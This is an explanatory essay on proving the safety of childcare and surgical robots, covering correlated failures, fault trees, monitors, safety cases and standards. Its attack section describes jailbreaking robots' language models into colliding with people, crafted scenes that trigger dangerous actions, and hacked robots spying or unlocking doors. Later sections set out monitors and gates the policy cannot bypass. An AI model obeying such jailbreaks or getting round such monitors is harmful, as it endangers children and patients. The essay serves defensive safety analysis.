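Nannies' mistakes are not fully independent either. If a popular first-aid course taught a dangerous technique, everyone who took the course might use it. But they would use it on different days, and some would have forgotten it or learned a better one elsewhere.

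Driverless taxis have already failed in groups. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated road. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction". The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* adds that some passengers were reportedly stuck for nearly two hours.

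An event that affects many robots at once can also overwhelm the people meant to help them. When a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. But the cars sometimes send requests for a remote worker to confirm what they should do, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service until the next day, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

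The same problem could affect childcare robots that rely on teleoperation when they get stuck. Suppose each of 10,000 robots needs an operator for three minutes in every 100 hours. On average, five operators would be busy, so a company might keep ten on duty. If a power cut made a third of the robots call at once, ten operators would need nearly 17 hours to answer them all.

### Two safeguards that fail together

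A common-cause failure, like the spilled bath that disables both motors in a robot's knee, can also make two separate safeguards fail together. Suppose a family with a pond has a robot that watches their toddler and an alarm at the water's edge, and each fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in a million.

But suppose one failure in ten disables both the robot and the alarm, perhaps because they use the same router. The chance of a shared failure is then a tenth of one in 1,000, or one in 10,000. Separate failures on the same occasion add less than one in a million. The family is about 100 times more likely to lose both than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

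If each of two safeguards fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures affects both, the chance that both fail is βp + ((1 − β)p)². When p is small, the first term makes up nearly all of the total. Adding a third safeguard that used the same router would therefore achieve almost nothing, but giving the alarm its own connection could help a great deal. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the separate connection cut the shared failures from 10% to 1%, both safeguards would fail together about once in 91,000 occasions.

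β is hard to determine. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Showing by testing alone that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million occasions would take about three million occasions without a joint failure. Avoiding such a large test is one of the main reasons to multiply the two safeguards' failure rates.

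### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A spare computer does not protect against a software fault if it runs the same program. One proposed remedy, called N-version programming, has several teams write the program separately and uses the output that most versions produce. It works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently of one another. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and checked its output against a heavily tested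 reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students often made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false on a computer with limited precision. More than one overlooked a way that three points can lie on a straight line. Attending the same university did not explain the overlap, because the common faults Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately get them wrong in the same way. In a follow-up, Brilliant,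 Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce such faults.

The experiment covered one problem, with short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that writing several versions may achieve less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also describe systems that use two programs to detect a fault without a vote. On Swedish railways, for example, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. That works because a red signal is a safe state, but a robot halfway down the stairs with a baby has no equivalent. Comparing two programs also fails to detect a fault when both make the same mistake.

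In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Models from several companies, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

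Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting protects well against a single bad program but not against a fault that two of the three share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or instructions.

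### Do different models make different mistakes?

A robot from another company may not give a hospital an independent second opinion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so shared training need not explain the whole gap. When both were wrong, accurate models agreed more often than inaccurate ones did, even when different companies had made them. If that continues, robots with human-level cognition could make fewer mistakes than today's models but share a larger proportion of them.

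Choosing models that differ more seems to reduce shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the similarity of 38 models by measuring how much a program could compress their answers when it processed them together. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086, so even those pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

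The evidence closest to surgery comes from Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*. They gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics. All seven failed 11 of the cases. About six such shared failures would be expected if the systems failed independently and the cases were equally hard. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. But the doctors had picked cases they expected to defeat AI, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often the systems would fail with ordinary patients. Some cases may also have been hard for anyone, and no surgeons took the test for comparison.

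The measured overlap between AI systems' errors can depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared systems from six AI companies on questions that at least one of them got wrong. Most of the six failed together on 47% of these questions under one marking method, but on only 14% under another.

People also share mistakes, so comparing AI models with people matters more than comparing them with chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figure comes from other research, and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now old, but the difference is large.

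These studies tested answers and computer code, not robots handling children or patients. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), 13 general models controlled robots and showed the same four types of failure, including trouble finding the same physical feature in pictures from different cameras. Robots that share a weakness may not fail at the same moment, but a hospital that bought its second robot from another company should still expect less protection than it would get from two robots that failed independently.

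### One repair for every robot

A shared model also lets warnings spread faster and more widely than they do among human workers. A nanny who discovers that a certain stair gate pops open when a child leans on it may warn a few friends. A robot's manufacturer could warn all 10,000 robots overnight, including those that have never encountered that gate.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven into motorway construction zones at least 13 times, and the company recalled nearly 3,900 of them to fix the software, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). One software fix can correct this mistake in thousands of cars, whereas the human drivers who make it can't all be corrected at once.

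Whether this advantage outweighs the shared risk depends on how quickly injuries occur. Suppose a fault gives each of N robots a daily chance λ of injuring a child, and the manufacturer needs T days after the first injury to find the cause and stop or repair the robots. The expected number of further injuries is about N × λ × T. With 10,000 robots, a one in 100,000 chance per day and three days to respond, the expected number is 0.3. If 10,000 nannies had a habit that carried the same daily risk, and each learned only from her own accidents, they would injure a child about every ten working days, for years.

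The result is very different for the update that injures 250 children in a day, because the repair would come after the harm. Fleet-wide correction is therefore a strong argument for robots when a fault causes scattered accidents, but almost no argument when it causes harm across the fleet within hours.

A manufacturer can limit the harm from some faults by releasing updates in stages. If it had sent the bad update to only 100 robots on the first day, two or three children would probably have been injured instead of 250. Staged releases don't work for a fault that stays hidden until some outside event, such as a heatwave or a power cut, because by then every robot may have the update.

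The repair may also fail. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) warns that retraining a whole robot model is costly and may not remove the underlying fault, and calls for ways to find which internal parts caused a particular accident. In the meantime, the manufacturer may have to stop every robot. Ten thousand families would then need another carer on the same morning, whereas nannies rarely all fall ill at once. Hospitals could postpone planned operations for a few days and treat emergencies if they still employed surgeons who operated regularly.

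Running two different models, each in half of the robots, would roughly halve the harm done on the worst day if the models shared few faults. But each model would gain experience half as fast, and the manufacturer would have to check separately whether each lesson from one model applied to the other. Using two models is probably still better for childcare, because a single day could be so harmful.

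### An attacker does not wait for chance

Accidents happen when a robot meets a situation it handles badly. An attacker can look for such a situation and create it, so a robot's accident rate is a poor guide to how well it would resist an attack.

Suppose a robot misreads one scene in a million. An attacker who can run the same model and test it on three million random scenes has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it misreads. He can then cause that failure whenever he wants. In practice he would not search at random, so he might need far fewer attempts. A clean record is weak evidence that the robot is safe from attack, because it may only mean that nobody has tried.

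A stranger could also deceive a nanny, for example by persuading her that he is the child's uncle. But he cannot practise on a copy of her beforehand, and a story that she believes may not convince another nanny. A scene that fools one robot will probably fool every robot with the same model. It may also fool robots with different models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which misleading inputs designed for one model also defeated others, to the extent that the models had a similar structure.

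Robots that use language models can also be vulnerable to jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite research showing this in commercial robots, where it could lead to deliberate collisions with people. They add that an attacker could design a scene or written instruction that makes a robot act dangerously, and that defences which check only images or only language might miss the attack.

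Human-level cognition should help against some of these attacks. A robot that understood why the pond gate stays shut would be harder to talk into opening it, and might call the parents if a stranger's request seemed odd. But good judgement would not help if an attacker replaced the software that produced it.

Attacks also invalidate the estimate of how often safeguards fail together. The one-in-a-million chance that both the robot and the pond alarm fail assumed that nothing linked their failures. An attacker who wants both to fail can disable one and then try to disable the other, so the failures would have a common cause.

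### Cameras, strong arms and a network link

Someone who hacked a childcare robot could move its cameras and microphones around the house, whereas a hacked baby monitor shows only one room. Perlo and colleagues note that such robots could watch people's behaviour in ways that fixed cameras can't. The hacker could also learn what the robot has to know about the family to do its job, including when the parents will be out. They could make the robot unlock the front door for a burglar or injure a child, since a robot that can lift a struggling toddler out of the bath is strong enough to hurt him.

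The network link increases both dangers. Someone who gained control of a manufacturer's update system could reach all 10,000 robots from anywhere, whereas a burglar has to visit houses one at a time. The attacker could also make all the robots fail on the same day and choose when that happens.

Researchers have paid less attention to attacks on robots than to falls and collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

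An operating room is easier to protect. Hospital staff control who comes near the robot, and they can take over if its instruments start to move strangely. Remote surgery is more exposed because an attacker could try to delay or alter the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. A robot that could operate by itself, with its model stored on board, would be safer in this respect because staff could disconnect it from the network before surgery.

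A family could disconnect a childcare robot too, but they would lose software repairs, the remote operator and the robot's ability to call an ambulance. A manufacturer could instead let the robot call for help at any time but install new software only while a parent is at home. Urgent repairs would arrive a few hours late, but an adult would be more likely to be in the house when a faulty update caused a problem. This would protect less well against an attacker, who could write software that waits until the parents leave.

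## What engineers would have to build and document

No company could run childcare robots for 600 million hours before selling them. It would have to argue for their safety from evidence about their parts, their safeguards and their early use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and railways already work this way. For a robot, the work has seven steps:

1. Fix the operating limits, which are the places, tasks and conditions in which the robot may work.
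2. Find the hazards that could arise within those limits.
3. Set a target for how rarely each hazard may cause harm.
4. Design safeguards that can meet the targets.
5. Gather evidence that the robot and its safeguards work.
6. Write the safety case, a structured argument, backed by the evidence, that the robot is safe enough for its stated use.
7. Monitor the robot in use, and go back to the earlier steps when something changes.

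### Where the robot may work and what could go wrong

A limit such as "indoor operation" is too vague, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework from the company Xspark AI and several Chinese universities. It recommends specifying the robot's version, tools and loads, the kinds of contact it may make, how close people may come and who supervises. A manufacturer might limit its first childcare robot to one child aged three to five, in a single-storey flat, with an adult at home. The robot would have to check that it was within these limits before and during each task. If a neighbour dropped off a baby, it would have to tell the adult that it could no longer be in charge.

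Engineers then look for hazards systematically. In one widely used method, called STPA, they ask what would happen if the machine performed each action at the wrong time, stopped too soon or never did it. For a bath, they would find that the robot could harm a child by putting her in before checking the temperature or by walking away before lifting her out. Engineers also study accident records, which include many drownings among childcare deaths. With either method, they will miss hazards that nobody has met or imagined.

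### A toddler left in the bath

Engineers can set the target for each hazard by starting from the human baseline. If children in human care die at a rate of about five per billion hours, and each child receives 2,000 hours of care a year, about one child dies per 100,000 child-years. If the designers allow a tenth of this risk for bathing, and the robot gives each child 200 baths a year, the target is five drownings per billion baths.

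Engineers build a fault tree by starting with the harm and working back to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If several events must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, provided that the events are independent.

The child can drown only if the robot fails to look after her while she is in the water, she gets into difficulty during that time, and an independent alarm fails to bring help. The alarm, a sensor on the bath with its own battery, sounds when no carer is within reach or the robot reports a fault. If the parents are out, the alarm can only call the robot back.

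A robot watching a child in the bath can fail in three ways. In a perception failure, it mistakes a bundle of towels for the child and concludes that she is out of the water. In a decision failure, it knows she is in the water but leaves to answer the door. In a movement failure, it stays beside her but can't lift her out because a joint is broken.

The probabilities below are invented, except the one for movement, which is based on the earlier example of a robot with a joint fault every 500 hours. That rate is one fault per 2,000 fifteen-minute baths. We assume that one fault in ten leaves the robot unable to lift the child. We also assume that, in every case, the child gets into difficulty one time in 20.

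| Failure | Chance per bath | Chance that the alarm brings no help | Drownings per billion baths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Decision | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Movement | 1 in 20,000 | Certain | 2,500 |

The total is about 2,555 drownings per billion baths, more than 500 times the target. Decision errors make up nearly two-thirds of the robot's failures, but movement faults cause 98% of the drownings, because a robot that can't move can't return when called. A manufacturer that spent its whole budget on better judgement would therefore prevent few of the deaths.

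An adult in the house makes the biggest difference. If she answers the alarm in time in 99 cases out of 100, movement faults cause 25 drownings instead of 2,500, and the total falls to 80. Adding a monitor that stopped nine in ten of the robot's attempts to leave would reduce the total to 35. Backup motors that made movement faults a tenth as likely would then reduce it to 12.5, and a second kind of sensor that made perception faults a tenth as likely would reduce it to 8. If the alarm and the adult together then failed only once in 200 times, the total would be 4, just inside the target.

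That leaves a margin of one drowning per billion baths for failures that disable the robot and the alarm at the same time, such as a faulty update sent to both. One such failure per 50 million baths would use up that margin.

The parents could also bathe the child themselves. Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and for the first childcare robots this would be by far the most sensible solution.

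### A monitor that can overrule the policy

A robot's policy may have billions of parameters, and nobody can check what it will do in every situation. A separate monitor with a few fixed rules is easier to check. Suppose the robot may leave the bathside only if the bath is empty or it is holding the child. The monitor needs three yes-or-no inputs: whether there is water in the bath, whether the robot is beside it, and whether the robot's arms are carrying the child's weight. Engineers can verify that the program responds correctly to all eight combinations of these inputs. If the robot breaks the rule, the monitor sounds an alarm and sends the robot back.

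A cruder rule, that the robot must stay beside a full bath, would need only two inputs. But it would stop the robot from carrying the baby with it when it goes to help her choking brother. Each sensible exception adds an input and doubles the number of combinations, so a monitor with many exceptions becomes hard to verify.

The monitor should have its own computer, power and sensors, and the policy should have no way to switch it off. The sensors should be of different kinds, because steam can fog two cameras at once but will not affect a float that measures the water level.

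Other safeguards limit the harm a mistake can cause. A speed limit helps because a moving arm's energy rises with the square of its speed. A four-kilogram forearm carries two joules at one metre per second and only half a joule at half that speed. A limit on force might prevent the robot from giving a choking child back blows, so the monitor could allow more force in a first-aid mode that also calls an ambulance.

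To be fail-operational, a robot needs backup power and control that last until the child is safe. During a bath, a second battery and controller need to work only long enough for the robot to lift the child out and lay her on the floor.

### Dangers that a simple monitor misses

A simple monitor cannot recognise most semantic hazards. It could stop a robot from swinging a knife too fast, but not from slowly handing the knife to a two-year-old.

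*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts this limit of physical monitors and proposes two gates. A decision gate checks each plan for dangers that depend on meaning, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove, and either blocks the plan or asks the user about it. An action gate checks each movement for physical dangers and can slow, redirect or stop it. A separate set of monitors estimates risk for both gates. The gates and monitors share no parameters or training objectives with the models they check, and those models cannot bypass them.

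In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child moves into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze with the pan in its hands. In the proposed design, the monitors convert the danger into a minimum distance that the action gate can enforce, such as one metre for a hot pan and 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision. The robot then slows down and takes the pan to a counter further away. The decision gate stops the plan only if the robot can't keep that distance.

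Some developers would rather train safe behaviour into the model. Kim and colleagues agree that this improves typical behaviour, but point out that when such a model makes a mistake, nothing outside it can stop the action. This is a strong argument for the action gate, because engineers can check its physical rules. It is weaker for the decision gate, which may need a large model to understand why a knife or a blueberry is dangerous, and engineers can't verify that model any better than they can verify the policy.

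Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers may share training data and so make the same mistakes. A large model may also take too long to answer, so they suggest that the action gate could make the robot move cautiously while it waits. They argue for their design with examples rather than experiments, so it is unclear how many accidents a decision gate would prevent.

Designers can handle some familiar hazards with sensors or physical limits instead of relying on the robot to understand them. The bath monitor works without any concept of drowning, and a robot that can't open the knife drawer doesn't have to judge who should have a knife. The decision gate would then be the main protection only against dangers nobody anticipated, which are also the hardest to test for.

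### Asking for help

A robot should ask a person when it is unsure, but not so often that people stop answering. Kim and colleagues mention conformal prediction, a method that can help decide when to ask. Developers collect situations in which they know the right choice and record the probability the robot's model gave it. They then find a cut-off that this probability reached in, for example, 95% of those situations, with a small correction for sample size. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off and asks for help unless exactly one is left.

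Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and a parent tells the robot to give a girl "the medicine in the fridge". The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her antibiotic, 0.3 to her brother's and 0.1 to a cough syrup. Two options reach the cut-off, so it asks the parent which one they meant.

The options the robot keeps will include the right one at least 95% of the time on average, even if the model's own probabilities are poor, as long as new situations resemble the ones the developers collected. For medicine, 95% is far too low. A useful guarantee of 99.9% would take at least 999 collected examples, and the robot would ask for help more often. The guarantee fails in situations unlike the examples, which are often the ones where the robot most needs help.

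### People watch reliable machines badly

A robot can rely on asking for help only if someone is ready to give it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. A more reliable robot makes this problem worse, because its supervisor sees fewer faults and gets less practice at taking over.

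An emergency button gives little protection if the person beside it lacks the information, training or time to use it well, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also argues. When the robot hands over control, it should explain what it was doing, what has gone wrong and how long the person has to respond. The robot and the person must also be clear about who is in charge. Otherwise each may expect the other to act, as happened when children from childcare centres drowned while several adults were watching.

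Drills can keep supervisors alert. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners notice them. A surgical robot could occasionally propose a wrong cut, with its instruments locked, and record whether the surgeon rejected it. Engineers could also use the measured rate of missed errors in the fault tree, as the failure rate of the human fallback. The surgeon might find the false proposals irritating, and the robot would have to stop making them during a real emergency.

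Some factory safeguards would not work in a home because they rely on a person to step in. In the robot cell that Ding and colleagues built, the humanoid stays stopped after an alarm until someone resets it. A childcare robot that did the same while the parents were out would leave the child unattended.

### Evidence and the safety case

The bath hazard is much easier to test in parts. Showing directly that the robot meets its target would take 600 million baths without a drowning, whereas it would take about 600 successful drills to show that the alarm and the adult together fail less than once in 200 times. For the other failures, the improved design requires rates between one in 100,000 and one in a million baths. Confirming those rates would take between 300,000 and three million trials, which developers could attempt with simulations, dummies and motors running on a bench.

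The saving depends on the assumption that the parts fail independently, which no feasible test can establish. Engineers have to support that assumption through the design, for example by giving the alarm a different manufacturer, battery and sensor. They also can't measure the one in 20 chance that the child gets into difficulty, because that would mean leaving toddlers alone in baths.

A manufacturer that started from a published robot model would have little safety evidence to build on. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) compared 324 models using 149 criteria for industrial use. Only 11 models (3.4%) met any of the safety and compliance criteria, and only one met the criterion for reacting to danger in real time. The best model overall, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12% of all the criteria.

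A language model rated the models from published papers. Kube and colleagues compared its ratings of three models with an expert's. It missed 23% of the criteria that the expert accepted and accepted 2% of those the expert rejected, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. A company may also add safeguards that no paper describes, and the criteria suit factories better than homes. But for 81% of the models, the language model found something in the paper about real-time safety, so most papers mentioned the subject without meeting the criterion.

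The safety case connects this evidence to a claim. For the bath, the claim might be that version 3 of the robot is safe enough to bath children aged one to three in homes where an adult can answer the alarm. Narrower claims about the alarm, the monitor, the motors and the adult support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions. A careful safety case does not count safeguards whose reliability is unknown. Ding and colleagues' robot also stopped for obstacles that its own laser scanner detected, but they left this safeguard out of their safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

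A safety case can become paperwork that supports a conclusion its writers have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A robot's safety case should therefore go to independent reviewers who are free to reject it.

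### Watching the robot in use

Engineers would have to check the safety case against what happens after release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses and "unsafe successes" as well as accidents. A robot that leaves a toddler in the bath for a minute, then comes back and finishes washing her, has completed the task, but its makers need to know that it left her.

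Engineers can also compare the estimates in the fault tree with the record. If they estimate that the robot tries to leave once in 10,000 baths, they should expect about ten attempts in 100,000 baths, including those that the monitor stops. If the estimate is right, the chance of 20 or more is only about 0.3%, so 20 attempts would be a good reason to suspend bathing and investigate. The manufacturer should decide before release what the threshold is, who must respond and how quickly, because it will be tempted to explain away bad figures once thousands of families depend on the robot.

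Changes can also invalidate the safety case, even when nothing has gone wrong. Engineers may have to repeat some tests after a new gripper, a software update or a switch to a younger child, and nearly all of them after a new body. Families may not want to share recordings from their bathrooms, so the robot could send only the sensor readings from around the time of each event.

Erikk Cass, of the data company iMerit, says humanoids are about ten years behind driverless cars in the systems they need to learn from failures (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit has a commercial interest in this claim, but the record of Waymo's taxis is far more detailed than anything published about household robots.

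### What the standards cover

Engineers would not have to invent every requirement themselves, but no present standard covers all of either job.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions that depend on electronics or software | A way to rate a learned policy's general judgement |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, widened to service robots in the new draft | Medical and industrial robots |
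| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Robots in homes and operating rooms |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and essential performance of robots that assist surgeons | Whether a robot's own surgical decisions are sound |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for driverless vehicles | Any required failure rate, and the particular hazards of childcare or surgery |

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. At SIL 1, a safeguard that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Each higher level lowers that limit tenfold, so SIL 4 means less than once in 100 million hours. If every dangerous failure killed a child, a robot would have to reach SIL 4 to be as safe as human carers.

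Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to a particular safety function and also set requirements for how engineers develop it. The Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues used as a comparison reaches SIL 3. In the calculation behind that rating, the switches that cut the power account for nearly three-fifths of the dangerous failures, and the controller for most of the rest. A manufacturer could realistically seek such a rating for the bath monitor, but hardly for a learned policy that does everything a babysitter does.

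The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is still the main standard for robots in the home. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The new version covers physical contact between people and robots and adds material on functional safety, which concerns safeguards that must work correctly when needed. A robot could meet the requirements for contact and still fail to notice that a child is choking.

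Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for industry. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and it was still a committee draft in June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave May 2028 as the approximate target for publication and called this fast for a standard.

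ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is at an earlier stage. The working draft sets out requirements common to industrial and service robots but excludes medical devices. It notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots, which would include small children. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a broader Chinese draft guideline. The proposed standards include ways to grade humanoids' abilities and to give each robot a unique identifier, which would make it easier to trace one after an accident.

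Sárosi's review also found that standards lag behind the technology. Some delay is unavoidable, since a committee can't write good requirements for a machine that nobody has used much. But a company selling humanoids for homes in 2026 does so without a safety standard written specifically for balancing robots.

Standards for surgical robots and autonomous vehicles are already in force. The surgical standard, IEC 80601-2-77, dates from 2019 and covers dangers such as electric shock and unwanted instrument movement, but it is written for robots that assist a surgeon. The vehicle standard, UL 4600, was first published in 2020. It may be the better model for an autonomous robot in childcare or surgery, because it requires developers to argue that their particular system is safe and lists what the argument must address.

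In the European Union, the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), legislators have moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

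### How the FDA would approach an autonomous surgeon

The FDA judges a medical device for a stated use, which resembles a set of operating limits. Most surgical robots have reached American hospitals through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A robot that decided for itself where to cut would have difficulty using this route, because Lee and colleagues found no comparable cleared robot at the two highest levels of autonomy.

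The manufacturer could apply for De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. But the FDA would more likely require premarket approval, its strictest route, for a robot that removed gallbladders by itself. The manufacturer would then need scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, to give reasonable assurance that the robot was safe and effective.

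Before testing such a risky device in a trial, the manufacturer needs permission from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. It can begin with an early feasibility study of a few patients, which lets it change the design before a larger trial. It can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for later software changes. The manufacturer has to specify in advance what it may change and how it will test the result, so the plan would suit a robot that was updated periodically better than one that kept learning during operations.

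In the United States, the states license surgeons, not the FDA. FDA approval of a robot would therefore not settle whether it could legally perform surgery without a surgeon in charge, or who would be liable if it injured someone.

A childcare robot would face much less scrutiny before sale than a surgical robot. The United States has no general system of premarket approval for household products, and its consumer safety regulator acts mainly after products are on the market. A manufacturer might therefore have to prove more to sell a robot that operates under a surgeon's supervision than one that looks after a baby alone.

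### From organs on a bench to patients

A sensible plan would give a gallbladder robot more of the operation only after it had done a smaller part well. The numbers below are suggestions, based partly on the 3/n rule and the human injury rates.

| Stage | What the robot does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organs on a bench | Identifies, clips and cuts the duct, with artificial bleeding and unusual anatomy | 300 organs with no wrong cut, and a correct stop whenever nobody could identify the duct safely |
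| 2. Live animals | Does the same while a surgeon stands ready to take over | 60 operations with no wrong cut, counting each rescue by the surgeon as a failure |
| 3. First patients | Clips and cuts after the surgeon has approved each cut | About 50 low-risk patients with no serious injury from the robot, and an independent review of every takeover |
| 4. Large trial | Does the same in many hospitals | At most one bile duct injury in 1,580 operations, counting wrong cuts that surgeons rejected |
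| 5. Whole operation | Operates while a surgeon supervises | 6,000 operations with no death caused by the robot and no takeover that prevented one |

The large trial has to count the cuts the surgeon rejects, because her approval is a safeguard. Otherwise the trial would measure how safe the robot and surgeon were together and show little about the robot alone. A hospital that always kept the surgeon could reasonably accept the combined rate, as long as the robot didn't make her less careful.

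*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes levels from T0 to T5 for how well the evidence supports trust in a robot. The robot that operated on the first patients would be at about T2, where safety still depends on timely human help. A robot that did the whole operation under supervision would need to be at T3, because it would have to recognise when to stop and ask for help in time. Operating with no surgeon in the room would require T4, at which a robot can handle foreseeable failures without immediate human help. Each level applies only to a specific task under stated conditions, so a robot at T3 for planned operations could still be at T0 for an inflamed gallbladder. The developers would have to collect new evidence before using it in an emergency.

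Hospitals might decide to stop after the large trial. The robot would then do the part of the operation it does well, and a surgeon would still be present to handle bleeding or unusual anatomy.

### From watching to babysitting

Childcare needs smaller steps, because a robot alone with a child has to handle whatever happens. The robot could begin without touching the child.

| Stage | What the robot does | Evidence needed to move on |
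|---|---|---|
| 1. Test homes | Responds to staged emergencies with dummies | 3,000 varied emergencies with none missed, including choking, open gates and full baths |
| 2. Watching | Raises an alarm while a parent looks after the child | Reviewers of the recordings find that it notices at least as many dangers as the parent, with few enough false alarms that parents still respond |
| 3. Helping | Plays and fetches things with a parent in the room | 1.2 million hours with no serious injury, counting each rescue from one as an injury |
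| 4. In charge with an adult at home | Looks after one child over three while the adult is in another room | Another 1.2 million hours with the same result, and adults who answer the alarm in time during unannounced drills |
| 5. In charge alone | Babysits for an evening, with a neighbour two minutes away | Independent approval of a new safety case, then a slow increase in the number of homes |

Even the watching stage could be useful, since a robot that noticed a toddler near a pond would help a family without lifting him. Engineers would also learn how the robot handled real homes, at much less risk than in a trial where it was in charge.

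The helping stage and the next stage would each need the 1.2 million hours calculated from Tennessee's injury rate, which would take 600 full-time robots about a year. Parents would have to report every rescue honestly, and some might not notice that they had made one.

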